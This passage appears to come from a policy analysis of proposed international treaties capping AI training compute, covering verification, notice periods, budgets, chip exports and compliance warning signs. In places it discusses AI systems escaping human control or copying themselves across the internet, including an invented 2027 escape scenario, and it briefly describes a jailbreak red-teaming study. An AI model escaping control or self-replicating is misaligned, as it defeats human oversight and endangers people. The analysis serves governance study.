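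Only Council members would pay for the technical body. If the Council had two members, one departure might remove half the budget. The draft also requires each party to set up or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research ban, which could give the agreement a defender inside each government.

**Inspection.** Within 120 days, each party would have to move every group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s into a facility that it has declared to the technical body. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Parties would update their registers every 90 days and accept continuous monitoring at the declared sites.

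The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But each inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could each veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, requires a three-quarters vote to block an inspection.

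The two governments would check on each other through their own intelligence services and through whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum. The technical body would also have to give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. This would help each judge compliance, but it would worsen the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, because whatever an inspector saw in a data centre would reach a rival's spies. The draft partly accounts for this by permitting more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites.

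**Revision.** The technical body could propose changes to the thresholds, and either Council member could veto them. If waiting would be dangerous, its director-general could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days. Council members could also amend the treaty by consensus, without asking the other parties to ratify. This is even faster than the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure, but it gives the other parties no vote. They could attend a review conference every three years and make recommendations.

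Scher and colleagues see the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to loosen the limits. The requirement also makes the limits harder to tighten. If researchers found a way to train dangerous models below the ceiling, one government could keep the old ceiling in place just by withholding its agreement after the 30 days.

The draft would let a party take protective actions against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if there were credible evidence that the state was trying to build superintelligence. The party would normally try sanctions and appeals to the UN Security Council first. It could then use cyber sabotage, seize chips or launch military strikes on AI facilities. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards.

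The drafters made this threat explicit because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement. The threat may be credible against a small state, but it is much less so against the United States or China, since each has nuclear weapons and could veto any finding that its own strike was unjustified. The precedents the drafters cite include the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran restricted inspections after those strikes, so even when force delays a programme, it can leave outsiders less sure of what remains.

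**Linked benefits.** The draft would presume approval for AI chip sales between parties and refusal for sales to outsiders. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the Council's consent even between parties, in case a country joined, built an industry and then left. Access to chips may be the draft's most lasting incentive for most countries, because they will want chips whether or not they still fear superintelligence. That incentive is weaker for the United States, whose firms design most of the chips, and the Iran deal showed how fragile an agreement is when its strongest party has little to lose by leaving.

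Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for any of these measures and propose introducing them in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The alert channel and the exchange of testing methods could serve as a first stage, but neither government has said it intends a second.

### What inspectors could check

A compute limit can be verified mainly because advanced training takes thousands of specialised chips. According to Scher and colleagues, data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. Whether they could find 1,000 chips is unclear, and detection may be quite difficult below 100. Sixteen chips would need about a week to reach the monitored threshold and two years to reach the prohibited one, so the drafters were willing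 to leave smaller clusters alone.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. But this narrow supply chain may not last. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. American export controls presumably encourage that effort. If it succeeds, inspectors will have to monitor factories in a second supply chain, in China.

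Once inspectors have located the chips, they have to find out what they are being used for. Owners may keep running existing models (inference) but may not train large new ones. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so inspectors could insist on slow connections between them. They could also measure power and heat, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. If the technical body decided that it could not tell permitted from forbidden uses, the owner would have to switch the chips off. This unusually strict default gives owners a strong interest in making verification work.

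Several parts of this system do not yet exist in a reliable form:

- *Monitoring built into chips.* A 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues, which the drafters use, estimated that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand tampering by a capable state. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since. Until such mechanisms exist, inspectors have to be on site.
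- *Monitoring inference.* It is much harder to tell whether an existing model is doing dangerous research than whether someone is training a new one. The drafters thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved a good deal since, so that judgement may already be out of date.
- *Checking the research ban.* Leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff by the drafters' estimate, and governments could interview many of them. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a different approach to AI without attracting attention.

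Money and time should narrow the first gap, and a treaty could require the parties to fund the work, as the draft does. The other two gaps are likely to widen if AI keeps improving before any agreement takes effect.

### A five-year limit with conditions for relaxing it

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, starts from a similar compute limit but asks how it should end. He found that none of the comparable treaties he examined, including the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, names the circumstances in which its purpose would be complete. These treaties mostly specify what happens if a party wants to leave before then.

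Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, that some weaker country outside could still develop advanced AI, and that no party can switch off another's data centres. A violator would therefore mainly risk its reputation. His proposal has four parts:

1. The limits last five years.
2. During that time the parties set up an organisation to propose "relaxation conditions", which would raise the ceiling step by step as the parties met them. The conditions must cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption.
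3. If the parties cannot agree on conditions within five years, they may extend the limits by two years or let them end.
4. A party may leave because of extraordinary events on four months' notice.

The parties would impose the limits first and work out later how to lift them. The 1985 ozone convention postponed limits until after further research, but Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for that.

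He judges possible conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks whether AI has really become safe to develop, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper and others try to stop anyone satisfying it. *Verifiability* is whether everyone can see that the parties have met it. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom governments keep to act on their own assessment, and *precedent* is whether earlier treaties have used something similar with success. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. His grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show the difficulty:

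| Basis for relaxing or ending the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent harm from AI | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
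| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a body specifies later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in safety and preparedness is the only highly accurate basis for deciding when to raise a treaty's ceiling, but nobody yet knows how to measure it well. Finke describes a 2025 experiment by Zou and colleagues, who paid testers to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days. Treaty parties who had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have raised the ceiling too soon.

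Another candidate is a council of experts that estimates the risk of catastrophe, but governments might disagree with its priorities or its caution. A record without accidents would be easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident, and safe use of today's models is weak evidence that more powerful ones will be safe. It is sensible to leave the choice to an organisation with five years to study the problem, provided it gets competent staff while governments are still worried enough to pay for them.

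The default when the five years run out is harder to defend, because a government that wants the limits gone only has to reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension. New START's last-minute extension in 2021 depended on a change of president, and five years is long enough for the fear that produced an AI treaty to fade. Finke mentions a variant in which a chosen group of parties could approve the conditions without unanimity. Applying the same rule to the two-year extension would remove much of this risk.

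### Why Finke would sometimes leave out the exit clause

The draft by Scher and colleagues uses a twelve-month notice period to disarm the departing state, while Finke's four-month period is meant to free that state quickly. Finke imagines an outsider that acquires enough chips to match the leading parties and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice at once could respond by the time the outsider was ready.

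Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT. But Japan ended the naval treaty at the first opportunity, and North Korea tried to leave a human rights treaty that had no withdrawal clause.

Finke also thinks the Vienna Convention's rule on fundamental changes of circumstance would likely apply if an outsider caught up. The rule might then let a party leave even if the treaty has no clause allowing it. But the rule requires that the change was unforeseen, and drafters who have discussed it in print could hardly claim that. If they want an outsider catching up to be a ground for leaving, they should write it into the treaty.

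### Company promises

Finke encourages AI companies to develop their own safety policies into conditions that a treaty could use. These policies set out what a company must do before it releases a more capable model, so they offer technical material that diplomats lack. They are weak restraints because a company can cancel its own policy.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic did not need anyone's consent to drop it and did not have to give notice. Its position made sense because a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less cautious rival, but the same reasoning applies to every company in the race. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, according to Finke, the heads of Anthropic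 and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development and doubted whether an international agreement was feasible.

### Limits that outlast their reasons

A treaty that is hard to weaken may remain in force after the danger has passed. AI could speed up medical research and economic growth, so an unnecessary limit could slow both for as long as it lasted. Lifting it later would not help people who had already died of diseases that better AI might have helped cure. This objection is especially strong for compute limits, because they restrict the size of training runs, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting model is.

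Scher and colleagues first respond that their draft gives up fewer benefits than it seems to. People could keep using existing AI, and research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. The technical body could also allow training above the ceiling for uses it considered safe, including self-driving cars and medical technology. They admit that the world would still lose some benefits, but they consider a 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure from expert surveys, far too great a risk to take to get those benefits sooner.

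The drafters also explain why they do not propose a short pause. Five years might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how difficult alignment is, and governments would need time for other problems such as mass unemployment. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the safety research. The drafters reply that a system capable of solving the problem might itself be unsafe, while a weaker one might not solve it in time. They would rather prepare for a long halt, which leaders can shorten later, than rely on leaders finding the will to extend a short one.

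Under their own rules, though, shortening the halt would require both Washington and Beijing to agree. A halt tends to freeze the two countries' relative positions, and whichever government preferred those positions could refuse to relax the limits regardless of the evidence on safety, or demand a concession on tariffs or Taiwan in return for agreeing. Requiring consensus therefore makes a limit that has become useless as hard to remove as one that still prevents a disaster.

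Finke's proposal makes the opposite mistake more likely, because its limits can lapse while the danger remains. The choice between the two depends largely on how likely and how permanent one thinks the catastrophe would be. If extinction is a serious possibility, a needless delay is the smaller mistake, since people can resume development later. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would reasonably worry more about the lost benefits.

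Limits based on what an AI system can do would, in principle, avoid part of this dilemma. A ban on systems that can copy themselves across the internet without human help, for example, would target the danger directly and might never need relaxing. But developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so inspectors might discover the forbidden ability only after the system had been built.

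Durable limits also carry a political risk, because governments could keep their powers to track chips, question scientists and watch where they work after the original reason for those powers has gone. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people, which would be worse. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and international oversight as safeguards, but leave each country to write these into its own law.

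## Working through the clauses for a limit on AI training

Suppose that in 2027 an AI system escapes its developer's control and does serious damage in both the United States and China. Within months the two governments agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The incident and the agreement are invented, but they let a drafter make the choices in order, with numbers. The case borrows its ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations, and its exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, from the draft by Scher and colleagues. It also rests on these assumptions:

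| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in training efficiency | 3 to 6 times | Published estimates, which vary widely |
| Time others need to respond to a departure | 12 months | A guess |
| Time to restart training with chips still on site | 1 month | A guess |
| Time to resume training after giving up the chips | 12 months | Loosely, data centre construction times |
| Fading of fear | Halves every three years | The earlier model of staying and leaving |
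| Existing AI models | None can do most AI research by itself | Necessary for the ceiling to work |

If the last assumption is false, the ceiling may not work at all. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a model could do AI research, inspectors would have to watch very small clusters as well as large ones. The model's owner also couldn't prove that every copy had been deleted, because ordinary training leaves many copies and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Companies are trying to build such models now, so an agreement reached a few years later might need quite different clauses.

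### Revising the ceiling

Training becomes more efficient when developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. If methods improve $g$-fold each year, a training run at a fixed ceiling will be worth $g^t$ times as much after $t$ years as on the first day. This is its effective computing power. To keep it from more than doubling between reviews, the parties have to tighten the ceiling at least every

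$$12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

months.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective computing power over five years | Longest safe gap between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 32 times | 12 months |
| 3 times | 243 times | 7.6 months |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 4.6 months |
| 16 times | About 1 million times | 3 months |
| 60 times | About 780 million times | 2 months |

The largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). With a threefold gain each year, a developer who stayed under the ceiling could match a run of that size after about four years, or after about two and a half with a sixfold gain.

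Nobody knows the yearly gain from better methods with much confidence. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate it at about sixfold. They placed many models' test scores on a single scale and used families of models trained in the same way at different sizes to estimate how much ability extra computing power adds. They attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. But only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and the resulting estimates range from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 per year.

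The highest figures in the table come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI, which also published the draft treaty. The post estimates gains of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. The older estimate of 3 times a year covers 2012 to 2023 and leaves out most of what developers do to improve a model after its main training run.

The ceiling might slow these gains. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues retrained small models without various modern improvements. They found that the improvements they tested made training less than 10 times more efficient in total, whereas an earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to two changes that help more as training runs grow, so developers held to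 small runs would benefit less. They extrapolated this effect of scale from models far smaller than commercial ones.

On the other hand, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 improvements used in two leading models and found that developers could have made half of them with eight H100 chips. Both findings could be right, since an idea may take little compute to discover and still help mainly in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the gain may come from better training data. A ban on research into training methods would therefore have to cover data too.

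Because these estimates are so uncertain, the parties should not have to reach a new agreement each time the ceiling needs to fall. Even the ozone treaty's adjustment procedure takes at least a year to bring a proposed change into effect, and in that time training could become 3 to 6 times more efficient. In this case, the ceiling halves every six months unless both governments agree to skip a cut. The treaty's staff publish a new estimate of efficiency before each cut is due.

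After five years, the ceiling would have fallen about a thousandfold. If methods improved threefold each year, effective computing power would have shrunk to a quarter of its starting level, and the parties could loosen the limit. If they improved sixfold each year, it would have grown about 8 times, compared with 7,776 times under a fixed ceiling. If they improved sixteenfold each year, it would still have grown a thousandfold, so the staff need to notice early if the schedule is too slow.

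The automatic cuts cannot continue forever. Sixteen H100 chips would take two years to reach the original ceiling, but only about six weeks to reach the ceiling in force two years later. As the ceiling fell, the parties would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually ordinary computers. The schedule probably gives them a few years to find out whether they can restrain efficiency research. If they can't, a limit on computing power will stop working regardless of its other clauses.

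### Notice and rebuilding

When a state leaves, the others have its notice period plus the time it needs to resume large training runs. In this case they need at least 12 months in total.

| Exit rule | Time for others if the state waits out its notice | Time for others if it ignores the notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months' notice, chips stay on site | 4 + 1 = 5 months | 1 month |
| 12 months' notice, chips stay on site | 12 + 1 = 13 months | 1 month |
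| 12 months' notice, chips removed during it | 12 + 12 = 24 months | 1 month |
| 4 months' notice, chips removed when the agreement starts | 4 + 12 = 16 months | 12 months |
| 12 months' notice, chips removed when the agreement starts | 12 + 12 = 24 months | 12 months |

Four months' notice with the chips left on site clearly fails. Twelve months' notice with the chips removed leaves a wide margin, but only if the departing state obeys the rules until the notice period ends. It must also not build new data halls or order replacement chips during that period, or the 24 months could shrink to little more than 12. Only removing the chips at the outset protects the other states against one that ignores the notice period, and even then any delay in detecting the breach leaves them short of time.

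The training itself would add little delay. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one site in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of 81,000 H100s in November 2026. At the efficiency implied by the draft's figures for 16 chips, 81,000 H100s working together could finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations in about two weeks.

The assumed 12 months for rebuilding is more doubtful. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that gigawatt-scale sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. The largest now take under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, last updated in November 2026. The fastest planned gigawatt site should take 12 months, as Finke notes, although a smaller leading site took only about four months.

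A state that gave up only its chips would still have the buildings, power and cooling. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days between a finished roof and the start of operation to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. With replacement chips ready, an emptied hall might be running again in about five months. The exit rule that gave 24 months would then give 17, which is still enough. Removing the chips at the start would leave only five months if the state ignored its notice period.

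The rebuilding time therefore depends mainly on how fast a state can replace its chips. The United States could probably get new ones from its usual suppliers if they kept delivering, while China would have to rely on its own much smaller production. A rule that requires both countries to hand over chips is harsher on China, so Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for something in return.

Removing the chips at the start would also shut down the AI services people already use. Scher and colleagues considered removal and estimated that a state might need a decade or more to rebuild if existing chips and the industry that makes them were gone. They still chose to let the chips run under monitoring, to keep the benefits of current AI.

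Slower connections between chips are a partial solution. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside it. One group could answer users' questions, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together. A state that wanted to restart training would first have to install new network equipment. If that took three months, its rivals would still be nine months short. Researchers are also steadily finding ways to train over slower connections.

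The agreement in this case requires 12 months' notice, slow connections from the first day and removal of the chips within three months of a notice. The parties accept the risk of a sudden breach because an agreement that switched off everyone's AI services might soon collapse. If one country broke the agreement, its rival could also restart its own chips within a month. That would restore the balance between them but end the restraint, so the 12-month response time includes time to persuade or force the violator to stop.

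### The fifth year

In the earlier model, a state with no other reason to stay leaves after about four years. If the agreement needed renewal after five years, governments would be deciding whether to renew it after they had already lost their original reason for it. A five-year term starting in December 2027 would also end between an American presidential election and the inauguration.

The limits in this case therefore continue unless a party leaves. Every five years, beginning in 2033, the parties hold a longer review of whether the danger still justifies the limits. The reviews begin that year so that a president who took office in January would have most of a term left to act on the result.

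If one government refused to relax a limit that had become useless, the other could still leave, though it would have to give up its chips to do so.

### Staff and money

Resident inspectors would need a larger organisation than most treaties have. Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. The remaining sites are probably smaller on average, so there must be well over 200 in all. If there were 300 sites with three inspectors each, plus 100 other staff, the organisation would employ 1,000 people, about twice as many as the chemical weapons inspectorate. At $250,000 a person, including travel and equipment, they would cost $250 million a year, and the salaries may still be too low to attract engineers whom AI companies also want.

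If the United States and China each paid half the budget, either could cripple the body by withholding its dues. Suppose instead that each pays 40 percent of a $250 million annual budget, other members pay the rest, and the parties put three years' budget into a reserve in advance, while they are still frightened. If either country then stopped paying, the $750 million reserve could cover the $100 million annual gap for seven and a half years.

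The whole reserve would cost less than 2 percent as much as a one-gigawatt data centre, the kind of site the body would inspect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power.

### Chips as the linked benefit

China has a clear reason to want American chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million Nvidia H200 chips would give it more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable.

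This benefit should last for some time. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two suggests that Nvidia's total lead in computing power will fall only from about 200 times to 100 times.

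In this case American firms may sell China 600,000 chips a year in two lots, each released after six months of clean inspections. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the sales would be worth $18 billion a year. The United States would then have something to lose by leaving the treaty, which was largely not true of the Iran deal.

The main objection is that the exports would help Chinese companies catch up. The Council on Foreign Relations makes this argument about exporting three million chips in a single year, and a fifth as many would presumably help them less. Each lot would also add to what China could use if it broke the agreement. Chips that can run models but not train them would avoid much of this difficulty. Scher and Thiergart list these among technologies governments need to start developing early, so ordinary chips would have to go to monitored sites with slow connections for the first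 few years.

Barnett suggests that other countries could use computing power in monitored data centres over the internet. A country that left the treaty would immediately lose this access, whereas one that had already bought chips could keep them.

### Supporters and opponents

These clauses would divide interests in both countries roughly as follows, though the groupings are guesses:

| | Likely supporters | Likely opponents |
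|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip companies with sales to China, firms that build services on existing models, unions worried about jobs, laboratories with money for monitoring research | Companies that train the largest models, investors in data centres, officials who want a military lead |
| China | Cloud companies that want American chips, regulators who already supervise AI services, institutes with money for monitoring research | Huawei and other chipmakers, military AI programmes, local governments with half-empty data centres |

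In the United States, opponents of a limit start out richer. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. Much of that investment depends on AI continuing to improve. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, as they already do against regulation, and to use their own systems to influence public opinion. The public may also resist restraint if people come to depend on AI for work or companionship, although job losses and misuse could increase support for it.

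Some leading AI companies might come to support the ceiling, since they could keep selling their existing models and new rivals couldn't train larger ones. DuPont came to support limits on CFCs once it expected limits regardless and saw a market for substitutes. The comparison is imperfect because DuPont had a new product to sell, while these companies have promised investors much better models than they have now.

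Drafters can help the weaker supporters by funding monitoring research at several laboratories in each country and writing the ceiling into national law. In China, where voters could not punish a reversal, the agency that handles inspections should also control applications for American chips, so that its officials have something other ministries want.

### What to secure first

Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose control of AI by how hard they would be to reverse. Better training methods and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. It is difficult to find chips after they have spread widely, or to narrow a supply chain that has broadened. A state's refusal to accept inspection is reversible. But a government may accept inspectors only while it is frightened, so reversibility alone is a poor guide to which clauses can wait. The order below also takes account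 of which clauses governments would accept only out of fear.

| When | What to secure | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | The ceiling and its automatic cuts, a halt to efficiency research, a count of chips at large sites | Nobody can withdraw a published method or be sure of deleting a dangerous model |
| First year | Exit rules, the reserve fund, national laws, controls on chipmaking machines and on sales to small buyers | Later governments may refuse the votes or the money |
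| Second and third years | Location trackers in new chips, chips that cannot train models, automated monitoring | The technology is not ready, and inspectors on site can do some of its work |
| Later | Conditions for relaxing the ceiling, a full list of exempt uses, voting rights for new members | The limits can operate without them, and the evidence should improve |

Work on the first row could begin before ratification if the governments applied those clauses provisionally. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the data centres. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Funding for that device is therefore needed in the first year, even though the device comes later.

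If the conditions for relaxing the ceiling are left until later, governments may never agree on them, and people who believe the ceiling is permanent may oppose it from the start. Setting a date in the treaty for a first proposal of those conditions, perhaps the end of the third year, would partly answer that objection without delaying the ceiling.

### Signs of decay

The parties could stop complying gradually, without either of them giving notice. The warning levels below are suggestions, and each sign also has an innocent explanation:

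| Sign | Level that calls for action | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed inspections | Two in a row at one site, or a general pause of more than three months | Illness or visa delays |
| Late dues | A main payer is six months behind | A budget dispute at home |
| Postponed reviews | No new date within 60 days | An election or a change of ministers |
| Missing chips | More than 5,000 unaccounted for | Breakages and poor records |
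| Skipped cuts to the ceiling | Two in a row | Evidence that efficiency is improving slowly |
| Preparation to leave | Purchases of fast network equipment, or money to refit empty halls | Ordinary commercial building |

The level for missing chips is a number of chips rather than a percentage because the concern is whether enough are missing to train a dangerous model. If a country had three million chips and inspectors accounted for 99 percent of them, 30,000 would still be missing, which is within the range Barnett gives for training a leading model.

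In a large agreement, lateness alone is weak evidence that a party plans to leave. Parties to the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but Finke notes that only 57 of 194 had done so by September. Most of the others presumably had no plan to leave. Lateness would be stronger evidence in an agreement that depends on two governments, especially if the late government also missed inspections or skipped a review.

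An inspection pause with no restart date deserves particular suspicion, even if both sides had a good reason for it. New START inspections stopped for the pandemic and never resumed. The agreement here therefore limits each pause to 90 days, and no further batch of chips leaves the United States until inspectors are back on site. If the United States caused the delay, its own companies would lose sales and have a reason to complain in Washington.
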